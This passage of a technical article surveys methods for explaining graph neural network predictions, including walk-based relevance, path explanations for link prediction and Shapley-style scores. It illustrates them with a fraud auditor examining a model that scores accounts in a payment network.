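Suppose a ReLU neuron receives messages of 3 from one account and −1 from another, so its output is 2, and its relevance is also 2. With $\gamma = 0$, the accounts get relevance shares of 3 and −1. With $\gamma = 1$, the rule doubles the positive contribution before dividing the relevance, and the shares become 2.4 and −0.4. As $\gamma$ grows, they approach 2 and 0. Each pair of shares adds up to 2, but none matches the effects of deleting the messages one at a time. Deleting the first would lower the output by 2, to 0, and deleting the second would raise it by 1, to 3.

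An auditor needs to know the value of $\gamma$ used to compute a set of walk scores. Setting it to 0 turns GNN-LRP into a repeated form of Gradient × Input, which multiplies each input by the model's sensitivity to it. Schnake and colleagues call this version GNN-GI and use it as a baseline. They prefer a positive $\gamma$ because gradients in deep networks are noisy, and they usually choose larger values near the input than near the output.

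Schnake and colleagues also show when the scores must add up to the model's output. A GNN uses the graph's edges once in every layer, so a network with $L$ layers multiplies $L$ edge weights together. If each layer's functions are piecewise linear and doubling their input always doubles their output, the model's output splits exactly into contributions from sets of $L$ edges. ReLU layers without biases meet this condition. Walks divide these contributions further because they also record the order in which the network used the edges. With biases, GNN-GI can leave a significant part of the prediction unassigned. According to Schnake and colleagues, LRP preserves the total better when the biases are negative.

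### From walks to nodes and edges

A long list of walks is hard to read, so users can add up the walk scores by node or by edge. A node's score is the sum over all walks that start there, and an edge's score in a given layer is the sum over all walks that cross it in that layer. The node scores add up to the output, and so do the edge scores within any single layer. Adding edge scores across all layers would count each walk once per layer.

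In the payment network, grouping by first node gives F and G 0.5 each, and each of the six edges also gets 0.5. These scores are the same in both models, so the grouping removes the difference between the models that the individual walks showed. Scoring the edges F→H, H→A and A→T as a set preserves that difference, since the set scores 0.5 in Model 1 and 0 in Model 2.

### What the 2020 experiments found

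Schnake and colleagues tested whether the scores predicted changes in the output. In the activation task, they rebuilt a graph node by node, each time adding the node that the explanation ranked most useful, and averaged the model's output across these steps. In the pruning task, they removed nodes in the order that should change the output least and averaged the change. The models included three GNNs trained on artificial graphs, a sentiment classifier for sentences, SchNet (which predicts molecular properties) and VGG-16, an image classifier that they treated as a GNN on a grid of pixels.

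GNN-LRP had the best result, alone or tied, in all but one comparison. The exception was the activation task on the sentiment classifier, where GNNExplainer scored 20.23 and GNN-LRP 20.05. On VGG-16, GNN-LRP scored 14.04, compared with 13.18 for LRP scores for single nodes and 12.03 for GNN-GI, which suggests that both the walks and a positive $\gamma$ helped. For the energy of molecules, GNN-LRP led GNNExplainer by only 10.47 to 10.41. SchNet's structure required $\gamma = 0$, so GNN-LRP and GNN-GI were the same method there.

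The sentiment classifier is the closest of these cases to an audit. Its graphs were the grammatical trees of sentences, with words as nodes. A simpler model that scored words one by one treated "like" as positive even after "didn't", while the GNN took the combination into account. But GNN-LRP also showed that the GNN counted "Hugh Grant" as positive evidence and "Sandra Bullock" as negative. Averaging walk scores over the whole dataset put "lewis" among the three most positive single words. An auditor could average scores in the same way to look for reliance on particular merchants or districts, without reading thousands of separate explanations.

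Walks also showed where VGG-16 combined evidence. The model is known to recognise dumbbells partly by the arm that holds them. The walks showed that its third and fourth blocks of layers detected the arm and the dumbbell separately, and the fifth joined them near the wrist. A map of important pixels would highlight both objects without showing where the network joined them.

### Scoring a subgraph without listing its walks

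The original procedure needs a separate pass through the network for every walk, and the number of walks grows exponentially with depth. If each account receives payments from ten others, 1,000 walks reach T in a three-layer network and a million in a six-layer one.

Listing them all is unnecessary when the auditor only wants the total for a group of accounts. Schnake and colleagues defined the relevance of a subgraph $S$ as the sum of the scores of all walks that never leave it. Xiong, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Higher-order Subgraph Attribution via Message Passing*, compute this sum in a single backward pass:

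$$r_l(m) = \sum_{m' \in S} T_l(m, m')\, r_{l+1}(m')$$

Here $r_l(m)$ is the relevance of node $m$'s neurons in layer $l$, and the matrix $T_l(m, m')$ contains the fractions from the GNN-LRP rule. At each layer, the method adds up the relevance arriving from inside the subgraph before passing it back. The result is exact for the same reason that $ab + ac$ equals $a(b + c)$. The computation grows linearly with the number of layers and with the square of the subgraph's size.

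For a subgraph of five nodes in a seven-layer network, the old method, which lists the walks, took 142 seconds, while the new method took less than 10 milliseconds. On a dataset of Reddit discussions, the old method ran out of memory or time, while the new one took about 0.2 seconds.

The definition excludes any walk that includes even one position outside the subgraph. Xiong and colleagues therefore multiply a walk's score by a discount $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, for each position outside, provided the walk visits the subgraph at least once. Walks that stay inside count in full. In the payment example, the subgraph of F, H, A and T scores 0.5 in Model 1 and 0 in Model 2 when $\alpha = 0$. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the scores are 0.625 and 0.5, because walks through G and B count in part. A larger $\alpha$ gives more weight to the surroundings but makes the two models harder to tell apart.

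The best value of the discount $\alpha$ depended on the data. On artificial graphs with random surroundings, a value near 0 identified the planted pattern best. On molecules and sentences, other values often improved the ordering of nodes. With $\alpha$ tuned separately for every method, the walk-based scores beat the baselines in six of eight comparisons. An auditor usually has no independent standard for tuning $\alpha$, so it would be better to report results for several values.

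### Searching for the most relevant walks

An auditor who does not yet know where to look needs the strongest walks themselves. Xiong, Schnake and colleagues (2023), in *Relevant Walk Search for Explaining Graph Neural Networks*, find them with the max-product algorithm, a standard tool for finding the most likely sequence of states in a probability model. Their first method, EMP-neu, searches for walks from neuron to neuron. The score of such a walk is a product with one factor per layer, so the best way to continue from a neuron doesn't depend on how the walk reached it. The search works back from the output and computes, for every neuron $a$ in layer $l$,

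$$\mu_l(a) = \max_b\, \left|T_l(a,b)\right|\, \mu_{l+1}(b)$$

where $b$ ranges over the neurons in the next layer. It also records which $b$ gave the maximum. Once it reaches the input, it picks the neuron with the largest value and follows the records forward to recover the whole walk.

The absolute values are necessary because two negative factors multiply to a positive score. The walk with the largest absolute score may therefore have a negative score, in which case the search must continue. To find the walk with the next-largest absolute score, the search groups the remaining walks by the layer in which they first differ from the top walk and takes the best from each group. It repeats this until it has enough positive walks. The results are exact, and later rounds can reuse most of the stored values.

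Auditors usually care about accounts rather than neurons, which makes the search harder. The score of a walk between nodes is a sum over many neuron walks, so many weak neuron walks can outweigh a single strong one. The best continuation now depends on which neurons the earlier part of the walk used. AMP-ave, the second method, ignores this dependence. At each node, it picks the continuation with the largest total over all neurons.

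The payment network shows how this can fail. In Model 1, a walk can continue from H through A or B, and each option carries a total of 0.5, but in different coordinates. If the search chooses A, it scores F→H→A→T correctly. But it then scores every walk from G through H as if it continued to A, which gives 0. It finds the equally relevant G→H→B→T only if it continues past walks that score zero.

The approximation did better on trained networks. Xiong and colleagues compared it with complete lists of walks for ten graphs from each of four datasets. It was generally accurate when $\gamma$ was at least 0.2, but poor when $\gamma$ was 0. They acknowledge having no theoretical guarantee of its accuracy. *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients* (2025) claims to find the exact top node-level walk in comparable time by keeping neurons separate until the final layer. A search that stores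 only one best continuation per node would still face the difficulty at H, so it would be sensible to check this claim against complete lists on small graphs.

In the largest test, which resembled following a money trail, Xiong and colleagues simulated infections among 1,000 people over four steps and trained a four-layer GCN to predict who would be infected. The network was 82.5 percent accurate, close to the 83.1 percent possible with full knowledge of the simulation. The five strongest walks included the true chain of infection with a recall of 94 percent, well above the recall of chains built from single-edge scores. This test assumes that the network relied on the real chains, which its near-optimal accuracy makes plausible but doesn't prove.

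Finding the top walk in these graphs took 0.14 seconds, and finding the top 1,000 took 86 seconds. The researchers estimated that scoring every walk would have taken more than $10^{11}$ seconds, or over 3,000 years. The search needs access to the network's weights and a propagation rule that fits the network's architecture.

### Combining message flows with Shapley-style scores

Shapley values can also apply to the messages inside a network. In *FlowX*, Gui, Yuan and colleagues (2022) treat message flows as the players, estimate their Shapley values from samples, and start training the final flow scores from those estimates.

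Feng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *FSX*, use messages to choose a small part of the graph and then let its nodes be the players. Their method has four steps:

1. Weaken the message on one edge in one layer, finish the run and record the absolute change in the output. Repeat this for every edge and layer.
2. Keep the most sensitive messages, 20 percent of the total in the experiments. Their edges and end nodes form the key subgraph.
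3. Give each coalition of nodes in the key subgraph a value. This is the model's score for those nodes alone, multiplied by a factor that rises with the sensitivity of the edges among them.
4. Add the nodes in 100 random orders and average each node's marginal contribution, with more weight on coalitions that contain sensitive edges.

Because step 4 uses unequal weights, the results are only "Shapley-like" and need not add up to the model's output. A flow in FSX is also a single message in a single layer, not a complete walk. In the payment network, blocking any one of the six messages that carry evidence lowers T's score by 0.5 in both models. Six edges in each of three layers make 18 messages, so a 20 percent limit would keep three or four, chosen arbitrarily from the six equal candidates. Even if FSX kept all six, every account would get the same score in both models because the example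 is symmetric.

Feng and colleagues tested FSX with three-layer GNNs on two molecule datasets and two sets of sentences. When they removed the top-ranked nodes, the predicted probability fell further with FSX than with FlowX, GNNExplainer and two other methods. FSX was also faster on average. The paper describes the sensitivity analysis as a single forward pass, but its published algorithm runs the model once for every edge and layer. This is manageable for a molecule but could require a lot of computation for a large payment network.

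### Credit along a causal graph of the features

Two further methods assign Shapley-style credit to the edges of a causal graph, rather than to those of the classifier's input graph, which connects accounts by payments. In a causal graph, the nodes are features and an edge means that one feature influences another. For example, age may influence blood pressure, and a model may use both to predict survival. Such a graph can show how features affect each other in the world, but not whether F's fraud report reached T through A or B.

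*Shapley Flow* (Wang, Wiens and Lundberg, 2021) starts with all features at their baseline values. It then follows one chain of causes at a time from its source to the model's output, switching each edge along the chain to the real value. When a chain reaches the output, every edge on it gets credit for the resulting change. An edge's final credit is its average credit over all the orders in which the search can visit the chains.

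Suppose a fraud report causes a bank to limit an account, and a model adds 1 to the account's score for the report and 1 for the limit. Both methods compare this account with a fixed baseline that has neither. SHAP gives each feature a credit of 1, while Shapley Flow gives 1 to each of three edges: report to model, report to limit, and limit to model. The edge credits show an auditor that half of the score came through the limit, although the report caused all of it. When the causal graph is flat, meaning that no feature influences another, each feature has a single edge to the model, and Shapley Flow gives that edge the feature's SHAP value.

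Wang and colleagues tested Shapley Flow on linear models, where the right answer is known. It made no error on direct or indirect effects. SHAP with independent features was also exact on direct effects but missed the indirect ones. Shapley Flow needs someone to supply a causal graph, and the researchers call the graph they drew for a health survey an oversimplification.

In the fraud example, adding up the credit on each feature's outgoing edges gives the report 2 and the limit 1, for a total of 3, but the model's score is only 2. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention*, propose DAG-SHAP to avoid this double counting. It fixes the value sent along one edge at a time, leaves the other edges unchanged, and averages the effect over all orders in which causes come before their consequences. A feature's score is still the sum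 of the credit on its outgoing edges, but now the report gets 2 and the limit gets 0, because the limit adds nothing beyond what the report caused.

In Shapley Flow, Wang and colleagues attached a separate source to every feature for the part of its value that other features did not cause, so the method can credit the feature for that part. Sun and colleagues also argue that it cannot, but this is true only if the graph has no such source.

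The baseline matters for DAG-SHAP as much as for SHAP. In one example, $X_1$ and a random amount $u$ both lie between 0 and 1, $X_2 = X_1 + u$, and the model outputs the larger of $X_1$ and $X_2$. For $X_1 = 1$ and $X_2 = 2$, Sun and colleagues use a baseline of 0 and get 1.5 for $X_1$ and 0.5 for $X_2$, which they present as evidence that $X_1$ deserves more credit. But their general definition uses the model's average output as the baseline, which is 1 here, and each feature then gets 0.5.

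## How path explanations are searched for between two nodes

When a model predicts a link between two nodes, users usually want to know how the nodes are connected. For example, if a shop's model recommends vanilla ice cream to a customer who bought vanilla cookies, a natural explanation is the path from the customer to the cookies, then to the attribute "vanilla", then to the ice cream.

A typical link predictor uses a GNN to compute a final state for each node, then compares the states of the source $s$ and the target $t$. With L layers, the score can depend on everything within L steps of either node, an area with about twice as many edges as the one around a single node. Since $m$ edges form $2^m$ possible subgraphs, doubling the edges squares the number of candidates. General explainers such as GNNExplainer also tend to pick scattered edges that don't touch $s$, $t$ or both.

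Searching only for paths between $s$ and $t$ rules out explanations made of scattered edges and leaves far fewer candidates than searching all subgraphs. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) prove in *PaGE-Link* that as a random graph of fixed density grows, the expected number of paths between two nodes becomes negligible compared with the number of subgraphs.

### The PaGE-Link algorithm

PaGE-Link is a post-hoc method for typed graphs. It works in four steps:

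1. Extract the neighbourhood, meaning all nodes within L steps of $s$ or $t$.
2. Prune it to its k-core by repeatedly deleting nodes with fewer than $k$ edges, but never $s$ or $t$. With $k = 2$, this removes dead ends, which cannot lie on a path between two other nodes.
3. Learn a mask, which is a weight between 0 and 1 for each remaining edge. The weight scales the messages that pass along the edge.
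4. Return the highest-scoring paths from $s$ to $t$ that fit within a budget of $B$ edges.

In step 3, the mask weight of edge $e$ is $\sigma(M_e)$, where $M_e$ is a learned number and the function $\sigma$ squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1. Training minimises the sum of two losses:

$$\mathcal{L}_{pred} = -\log P(\text{link} \mid \text{masked graph}), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{path} = -\alpha \sum_{e \in E_{path}} M_e + \beta \sum_{e \notin E_{path}} M_e$$

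The first loss is low when the model still predicts the link from the masked graph. The second raises the weights of edges in the set $E_{path}$ and lowers all others, with $\alpha$ and $\beta$ setting the strength of each effect. In every training round, PaGE-Link rebuilds $E_{path}$ from the five paths with the highest scores:

$$\text{Score}(p) = \sum_{(u,v) \in p} \left[\log \sigma(M_{uv}) - \log D_v\right]$$

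Here $D_v$ is the degree of node $v$, the number of edges it has. No term in the sum can be positive, so longer paths tend to score lower, as do paths through high-degree nodes. Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding shortest routes, finds the highest-scoring paths by using each edge's negated score as its length.

Zhang and colleagues penalise high-degree nodes because they are often generic. The attribute "grocery" also connects the cookies to the ice cream, but it connects them to everything else in the shop too.

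The degree penalty can outweigh the mask. Suppose one two-step path runs through a node with 3 edges, and the mask gives each edge on the path a weight of 0.2. Another runs through a node with 300 edges, and each edge on that path has a weight of 0.9. Leaving out the degree of $t$, which both paths share, the first path scores 0.2 × 0.2 / 3 ≈ 0.013 and the second scores 0.9 × 0.9 / 300 ≈ 0.003. The first path ranks higher, although the mask weights its edges as much less important. This may suit a shop, but in a fraud case the account with 300 partners could be the one the auditor is looking for.

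Suppose the company in the payment network treats T's score as evidence of a hidden link between F and T. Pruning with $k = 2$ deletes G, which has only one edge, although G's chargeback supplies half the score in both models. Two paths from F to T remain, one through A and one through B. They have the same length and the same node degrees, so the path loss favors neither. The prediction loss distinguishes them, because F's evidence travels through A in Model 1 and through B in Model 2. With a budget of three edges, PaGE-Link should therefore return the path that carries F's evidence in each model. With a budget of six, it would return both paths for both models, and only the order of the paths would differ between models.

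The running time grows with $|E_c| + R\,|E_c^k|$, where $E_c$ is the set of edges in the neighbourhood, $E_c^k$ is the set left after pruning, and $R$ is the number of training rounds. In tests on neighbourhoods of 20 to 5,500 edges, the time grew linearly. Zhang and colleagues left SubgraphX out of their comparison because its running time grows exponentially with the size of the explanation.

PaGE-Link explains only positive predictions. It could help an auditor ask why a model linked two accounts, but not why it missed a link.

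### What the PaGE-Link results measure

Zhang and colleagues report that PaGE-Link improved explanation AUC by 9 to 35 percent. Explanation AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen edge from the correct explanation has a higher mask weight than a randomly chosen edge outside it. On a citation network, PaGE-Link scored 0.928 and GNNExplainer, the better of two adapted baselines, scored 0.829. On an artificial shopping network, the scores were 0.954 and 0.608. The reported gains are therefore differences in AUC points.

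Measuring this requires a known correct explanation, which real data rarely include, so the researchers created one. In the citation network, they added a "likes" edge between an author and a paper if a short path without high-degree nodes already joined them. The limits were three edges per path and a degree of 30 for the nodes in between. They then trained a GNN to predict the "likes" edges and used the qualifying paths, up to five per pair, as the ground truth. They repeated the procedure on the shopping network with a degree limit of 15.

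The ground truth therefore consists of short paths through low-degree nodes, which PaGE-Link's score favors and the baselines do not. The test shows that PaGE-Link finds such paths when they are the right answer. It also assumes that the GNN learned the planted rule rather than another pattern that predicts the same edges.

The AUC evaluates the mask rather than the paths a user would see. Another test checked whether the edges with the highest mask weights contained at least one complete planted path. PaGE-Link's top ten edges contained one for 0.7 percent of links in the citation network and 16.3 percent in the shopping network. Its top 200 edges contained one for 64.5 and 90.7 percent, while neither baseline exceeded about 10 percent. The paths from step 4 do better and can reach 100 percent with a large enough budget.

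### GradPath

A knowledge graph stores facts as triples of subject, relation and object, such as (Angela, is sister of, Marco), and a completion model predicts missing triples. *Generating and Evaluating Plausible Explanations for Knowledge Graph Completion* (Di Mauro, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduces GradPath, which explains a prediction by considering only paths that connect its subject and object. The method was based on interviews in which people saw the stored facts with the most influence on a prediction. They looked for a path between the prediction's subject and object, and found unconnected facts nonsensical.

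ComplEx and DistMult, the models it explains, learn a list of numbers, called an embedding, for every entity and relation, and compute a triple's score from its three embeddings. Unlike GNNs, they pass no messages along paths when making a prediction, so a stored fact can affect the prediction only through its effect on the embeddings during training.

GradPath estimates this effect with an older method called Gradient Rollback. Each time the model trains on a triple $t$, Gradient Rollback records the resulting change in the embeddings. For the subject's embedding $x_s$, the total over all training steps is

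$$\delta(x_s \mid t) = \sum_i \eta_i \nabla_{x_s} \mathcal{L}_i(t)$$

where $\eta_i$ is the learning rate and $\mathcal{L}_i(t)$ is the loss for the triple at step $i$. Training subtracts these amounts, so adding them back approximates a model that never saw $t$.

GradPath first lists paths between the subject and the object with an ordinary graph search that ignores the direction of edges. It then simulates the removal of each path from the training data. Let $G$ be the full set of training triples, $G'$ the set without the path $t_1, \ldots, t_L$, and $t^*$ the predicted triple. The path's score is

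$$\frac{1}{L}\left[\sum_{j=2}^{L} \Big(p(t_j \mid G' \cup \{t_1, \ldots, t_{j-1}\}) - p(t_j \mid G')\Big) + p(t^* \mid G) - p(t^* \mid G')\right]$$

Only the last difference measures the path's effect on the prediction. The others measure how much the earlier facts on the path make the next one more likely. A three-step path with differences of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.01 scores 0.27. Another with differences of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.3 scores 0.17 and ranks lower, although the prediction depends on it far more.

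In the kinship data, GradPath explains the prediction that Angela is Marco's sister with the facts that she is Pierre's daughter and he is Pierre's son. Gradient Rollback alone had listed (Charlotte, is sister of, Colin), which seems irrelevant but can affect the prediction because both triples use the same embedding for "is sister of". GradPath cannot return that fact because Charlotte and Colin have no connection to Angela and Marco. Its users therefore get an explanation that seems more relevant but may omit facts that affected the prediction.

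Di Mauro and colleagues acknowledge that GradPath may give up some faithfulness for plausibility. Gradient Rollback has a proven limit on its error, but the proof doesn't cover the removal of whole paths, where errors can accumulate. An auditor also needs gradients that were recorded during training. If nobody recorded them, the auditor would have to retrain the model, and the explanation would then describe the retrained model.

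### TxGNN's explainer

*A foundation model for clinician-centered drug repurposing* (Huang, Chandak and colleagues, 2024) presents TxGNN, which predicts whether an existing drug could treat a disease or would be unsafe for it. Its knowledge graph has about 124,000 nodes, including drugs, diseases and proteins, and 8 million edges. Its explainer scores the edges, then looks for paths.

The edge scores come from GraphMask. For every edge and layer, a small neural network reads the messages of the edge's two end nodes and gives the edge a score between 0 and 1. If the score is above 0.5, the message passes unchanged. Otherwise, GraphMask replaces it with a learned baseline vector. Let $z_e^{(l)}$ be 1 if edge $e$ passes its message in layer $l$ and 0 if not. Training solves

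$$\max_{\lambda}\, \min_{W} \; \sum_{l} \sum_{e} z_e^{(l)} + \lambda\left(\lVert \hat{p} - p \rVert^2 - \beta\right)$$

where $W$ stands for the weights of the small networks, $p$ for the original predictions and $\hat{p}$ for the predictions after masking. The aim is to keep as few messages as possible while the predictions change by no more than the margin $\beta$. The multiplier $\lambda$ sets the penalty for exceeding it.

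The explainer then displays surviving edges that form paths between the disease and the drug. For a rare disorder of water balance called NSIAD, TxGNN suggested amyl nitrite. The path ran from NSIAD to the gene AVPR2, then to congestive heart failure, then to the gene NPR1, and finally to amyl nitrite.

Huang and colleagues tested GraphMask's edge scores by measuring how well TxGNN predicted with only part of the graph. They used AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect ranking. TxGNN scored 0.890 with all edges and 0.886 with only the edges scored above 0.5, which made up an average of 14.9 percent of the graph. With only the other 85.1 percent, it scored 0.628. These results show that GraphMask clearly separated the edges TxGNN needed from most of those it didn't.

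The test keeps or removes 14.9 percent of the 8 million edges together, or about 1.2 million edges, while a user sees only a handful of paths. The result would be the same if the path through AVPR2 and NPR1 had no effect on the amyl nitrite prediction, as long as the retained edges as a whole preserved the model's accuracy. Testing the displayed path would require removing its edges and recomputing that prediction.

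The published formula may also make the explanations less specific than they appear. The small networks take only the messages at an edge as input, and these don't depend on which drug and disease the user has selected. An edge would therefore have the same score in every explanation, and only the choice of paths would be specific to the selected pair.

TxGNN also uses information that no path needs to show. After message passing, it blends a disease's embedding with those of similar diseases, which get the weight

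$$c = 0.7\,e^{-0.7d} + 0.2$$

where $d$ is the disease's number of neighbours for a given relation. With no such neighbours, 90 percent of the blend comes from similar diseases. With one neighbour the share is about 55 percent, and with many it approaches 20 percent. The displayed path for NSIAD happens to pass through a related disease, but it doesn't show how much of the prediction came from this blending.

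### Paths that the model did not use

All these methods restrict explanations to connecting paths. PaGE-Link favours such paths during training, GradPath lists only paths as candidates, and TxGNN's explainer displays only paths. An ordinary GNN link predictor is not restricted to paths. It computes the states of $s$ and $t$ from their separate neighbourhoods, and these states can match because the neighbourhoods look alike, even if no path joins $s$ and $t$.

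Suppose a model predicts a link between $s$ and $t$ by adding their node degrees, the number of edges at each. If $s$ has 40 edges and $t$ has 30, the score is 70. PaGE-Link would still return the best-ranked short paths, such as $s$–$a$–$b$–$t$. Deleting the edge between $a$ and $b$ leaves the score at 70, and deleting the edge between $s$ and $a$ lowers it to 69, as deleting any other edge at $s$ would. An auditor who saw only the path might wrongly conclude that the model had found a meaningful connection through $a$ and $b$.

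PaGE-Link's prediction loss doesn't prevent this error, because step 4 outputs only paths even when the loss gives high weights to all the edges at $s$ and $t$. GradPath offers somewhat more protection, because it requires an explanatory path to raise the predicted probability. TxGNN's edge scores don't favour paths, so important edges elsewhere may remain after masking, but the path display omits them. Walk scores such as those of GNN-LRP can include evidence from any starting node, including nodes that don't lie between $s$ and $t$.

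A path explanation is most likely to mislead when the path looks sensible. Two well-known researchers, two popular products or two busy accounts usually have many short paths between them, so a search will almost always find one that a person can make into a plausible explanation.

### Predicting from paths by design

If a model can use only paths, an explanation made of paths leaves out less. BioPathNet, which Hu, Oleshko and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing link prediction in biomedical knowledge graphs with BioPathNet*, describe, learns a representation of each pair of nodes instead of comparing two separately computed states:

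$$h(s,t) = \bigoplus_{p:\, s \to t} \; \bigotimes_{e \in p} w(e)$$

Here $w(e)$ represents an edge, $\otimes$ is a learned form of multiplication that combines the edges along one path, and $\oplus$ is a learned form of addition that combines the paths. BioPathNet uses a version of the Bellman–Ford algorithm, which extends partial results one edge at a time, so it doesn't need to list the paths. A GNN learns the operations.

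This design didn't reduce accuracy in the published tests. The preprint *BioPathNet* (Hu, Oleshko and colleagues, 2024) compares the model of the same name with R-GCN, a standard GNN for typed graphs, on predicting which biological pathways a gene belongs to. When both could use a large background network of biological interactions, BioPathNet had a mean reciprocal rank (the average of 1 divided by the position of the correct answer) of 0.549, and R-GCN had 0.355.

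Someone still has to select which paths to display. BioPathNet ranks them by gradient, which measures how sensitive the prediction is to a small change in each path. For the link between the gene CRY1 and the circadian rhythm, the top path ran through PER3 and ARNTL, two genes known to be involved in the body clock. But a gradient doesn't measure how much a path contributed to the score, and the ten displayed paths may account for only part of a score summed over many more.

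Node degree can still matter, because well-connected nodes usually have more paths between them. Hu and colleagues found almost no correlation between accuracy and node degree in three of their four tasks. In the fourth, drug repurposing, they found a weak correlation of 0.23, which they interpret as a tendency to favour well-studied drugs or diseases.

Their deletion tests on the same task suggest that many paths carry overlapping evidence. Accuracy fell only after they randomly removed at least half the background edges. Removing all protein–protein interactions had no noticeable effect on predictions of which drugs treat which diseases. A path through interacting proteins may therefore look like the mechanism behind a prediction even if the model could have ranked the drug just as well without it.

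## What an auditor can and cannot learn from each

The auditor of the frozen account has four questions, and neither feature scores nor path explanations are enough to answer all of them. The last column of the table gives a check the auditor can run on the model itself.

| Audit question | Feature scores, such as SHAP | Walks and paths | Check on the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the model use a forbidden attribute? | Yes, if the attribute is an input | Show which neighbours the evidence came from | Change the attribute, including in neighbours' records |
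| Which route did the evidence take? | Not from single scores | Walk scores show it | Cut a connection, then remove the source |
| What would change the decision? | Unclear when inputs interact | Unclear when there are several routes | Delete routes separately and together |
| Does the pattern hold across cases? | Averages by feature | Counts by type of route | Compare with cases the model did not flag |

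### Forbidden attributes

SHAP works well for checking whether a model used an attribute in a given case, provided the attribute is one of the model's inputs. With a fixed baseline, an input that the model does not use gets a score of 0, so a non-zero score shows, apart from sampling error, that the model used the attribute in that case.

A score of 0 is weaker evidence, because a feature the model uses can still get 0. If the baseline records every customer as male, replacing a male customer's gender with the baseline value changes nothing, so gender gets 0 even in a model that discriminates. The auditor needs a baseline that differs from the case in the attribute under investigation. On a graph, the players must also include the neighbours' features. T's own record contains no fraud report or chargeback, so an explanation limited to T's own features would give both a score of 0, although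 those on its neighbours account for T's entire score.

Deleting the attribute from every record may not help either. Bahi warns that a model can reconstruct a withheld attribute if it correlates with the connections. Suppose a payment company deletes nationality from its data. Customers of one nationality receive 90 percent of their payments from each other, and 80 percent of them use a remittance service that nobody else uses. On average, about 72 percent of the payments these customers receive come from users of the service. For other customers, who receive 5 percent of their payments from this group, the figure is about 4 percent. A GNN that averages over payers can easily distinguish the two groups, even when the customer it is scoring has never used the service.

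SHAP could show that the payers' use of the service raised the score, and walk scores could identify the payers, but neither would show the link to nationality. To find it, the auditor needs to know which customers belong to the group, and companies may hesitate to process such data. Providers of high-risk AI systems could already process sensitive data to detect bias, under strict safeguards. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) extends this permission to organisations that use such systems, and to providers and users of other AI systems, where strictly necessary.

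Some methods explain a disparity between groups rather than a single score. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) lists GNNUERS, which removes edges to study unfairness to consumers, and BIND, which estimates the influence of individual training nodes on bias.

*GRAFT* directly tests whether feature scores reveal a planted bias. The researchers added a yes-or-no feature to a dataset, setting it to "yes" for 95 percent of the nodes in one class and 5 percent of all other nodes. They trained a new GNN on the altered data, then used GRAFT to rank the features by their average absolute score over ten varied nodes from that class. The scores came from Integrated Gradients, though the method could also use SHAP scores.

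The test covered 11 combinations of dataset and architecture, with 500 to 3,703 original features. The planted feature ranked first in nine, second in one and third in one. On the Cora citation network, it stayed in the top 20 even when its value was "yes" for 60 percent of the class and 40 percent of the other nodes.

These results show that GRAFT can find a bias in the nodes' own features. They are weaker evidence that its ranking reflects the model because, as the paper concedes, counting which features are common in the class would also have found the planted feature. A stricter test would add a second feature that is just as common in the class but that the model cannot use. A ranking that reflects the model should pick out only the original planted feature.

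The experiment also did not include a proxy feature present only in a node's neighbours. GRAFT's published formula multiplies each feature's credit by the explained node's own value for that feature, so a feature absent from that node gets 0. In the remittance example, GRAFT would miss the payers' use of the service whenever the customer did not also use it.

### Routes

In both payment models, F's fraud report and G's chargeback have Shapley values of 0.5, and each of the six payments has a value of 1/6. The models differ in which payments work together. To measure this for F→H and H→A, an auditor needs four runs of each model:

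| Payments deleted | Score in Model 1 | Score in Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| F→H | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| H→A | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| F→H and H→A | 0.5 | 0 |

The interaction is the first score minus the second and third, plus the fourth:

$$\text{Model 1: } 1 - 0.5 - 0.5 + 0.5 = 0.5, \qquad \text{Model 2: } 1 - 0.5 - 0.5 + 0 = 0$$

In a linear network, this interaction equals the sum of the scores of all walks that use both payments. Only F→H→A→T uses both, so the results match its GNN-LRP scores.

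The same runs also work as an experiment, as in the booking error case earlier. Once H→A is removed, deleting F's payment does not change Model 1's score, so F's evidence must have travelled through A. The same deletion lowers Model 2's score to 0, so in that model the evidence came through B.

Shapley methods can therefore distinguish the two models if they report interactions as well as scores for single inputs. The interaction depends on which other payments are present. The runs above kept the other four in place. Without them, no evidence reaches T, and the interaction is 0 in both models. The Shapley interaction index averages over both situations and gives 0.25 for Model 1 and 0 for Model 2.

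The players must also include connections, because the two models' scores can differ only when a payment is missing. GraphSHAP-IQ changes only features, so it would compute the same interactions for both models.

With thirty payments, testing every pair takes 466 runs: one on the full graph, 30 with one payment missing and 435 with two missing. If the money passed through a second fork after A, the auditor would have to test groups of three. Even so, the auditor only needs to be able to run the model on altered graphs, whereas GNN-LRP requires access to the model's weights.

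### What would change the decision

Suppose two routes carry evidence to an account, and the model gives the account a score of 1. That score might require both routes, it might require only one, or each route might add half of it.

| Rule | Score with neither route | Score with one | Score with both | Shapley value of each | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both needed | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | +1 |
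| Either suffices | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | −1 |
| Each adds half | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

The Shapley values are the same whether the model requires both routes, requires only one, or adds 0.5 to the score for each, and a path explanation would list both routes every time. These rules have very different consequences for the customer. If the model requires both routes, proving that one payment was a mistake brings the score down to 0, but if either route is enough, the customer has to disprove both. The auditor can find out which rule applies by deleting one route and running the model again. The score will be 0 if both routes are required, 1 if either is enough, and 0.5 if each adds half.

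Deleting both routes together would not distinguish the rules. *Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2022) argues that a good explanation should be both sufficient and necessary for the prediction, and the two routes together meet both criteria under every rule in the table.

The decision also depends on the threshold the company applies to the score. In both payment models, two routes add 0.5 each. If the company freezes accounts with scores above 0.8, a freeze requires evidence from both routes. With a threshold of 0.4, either route is enough. SHAP and GNN-LRP explain the score, so their results would be the same for both thresholds.

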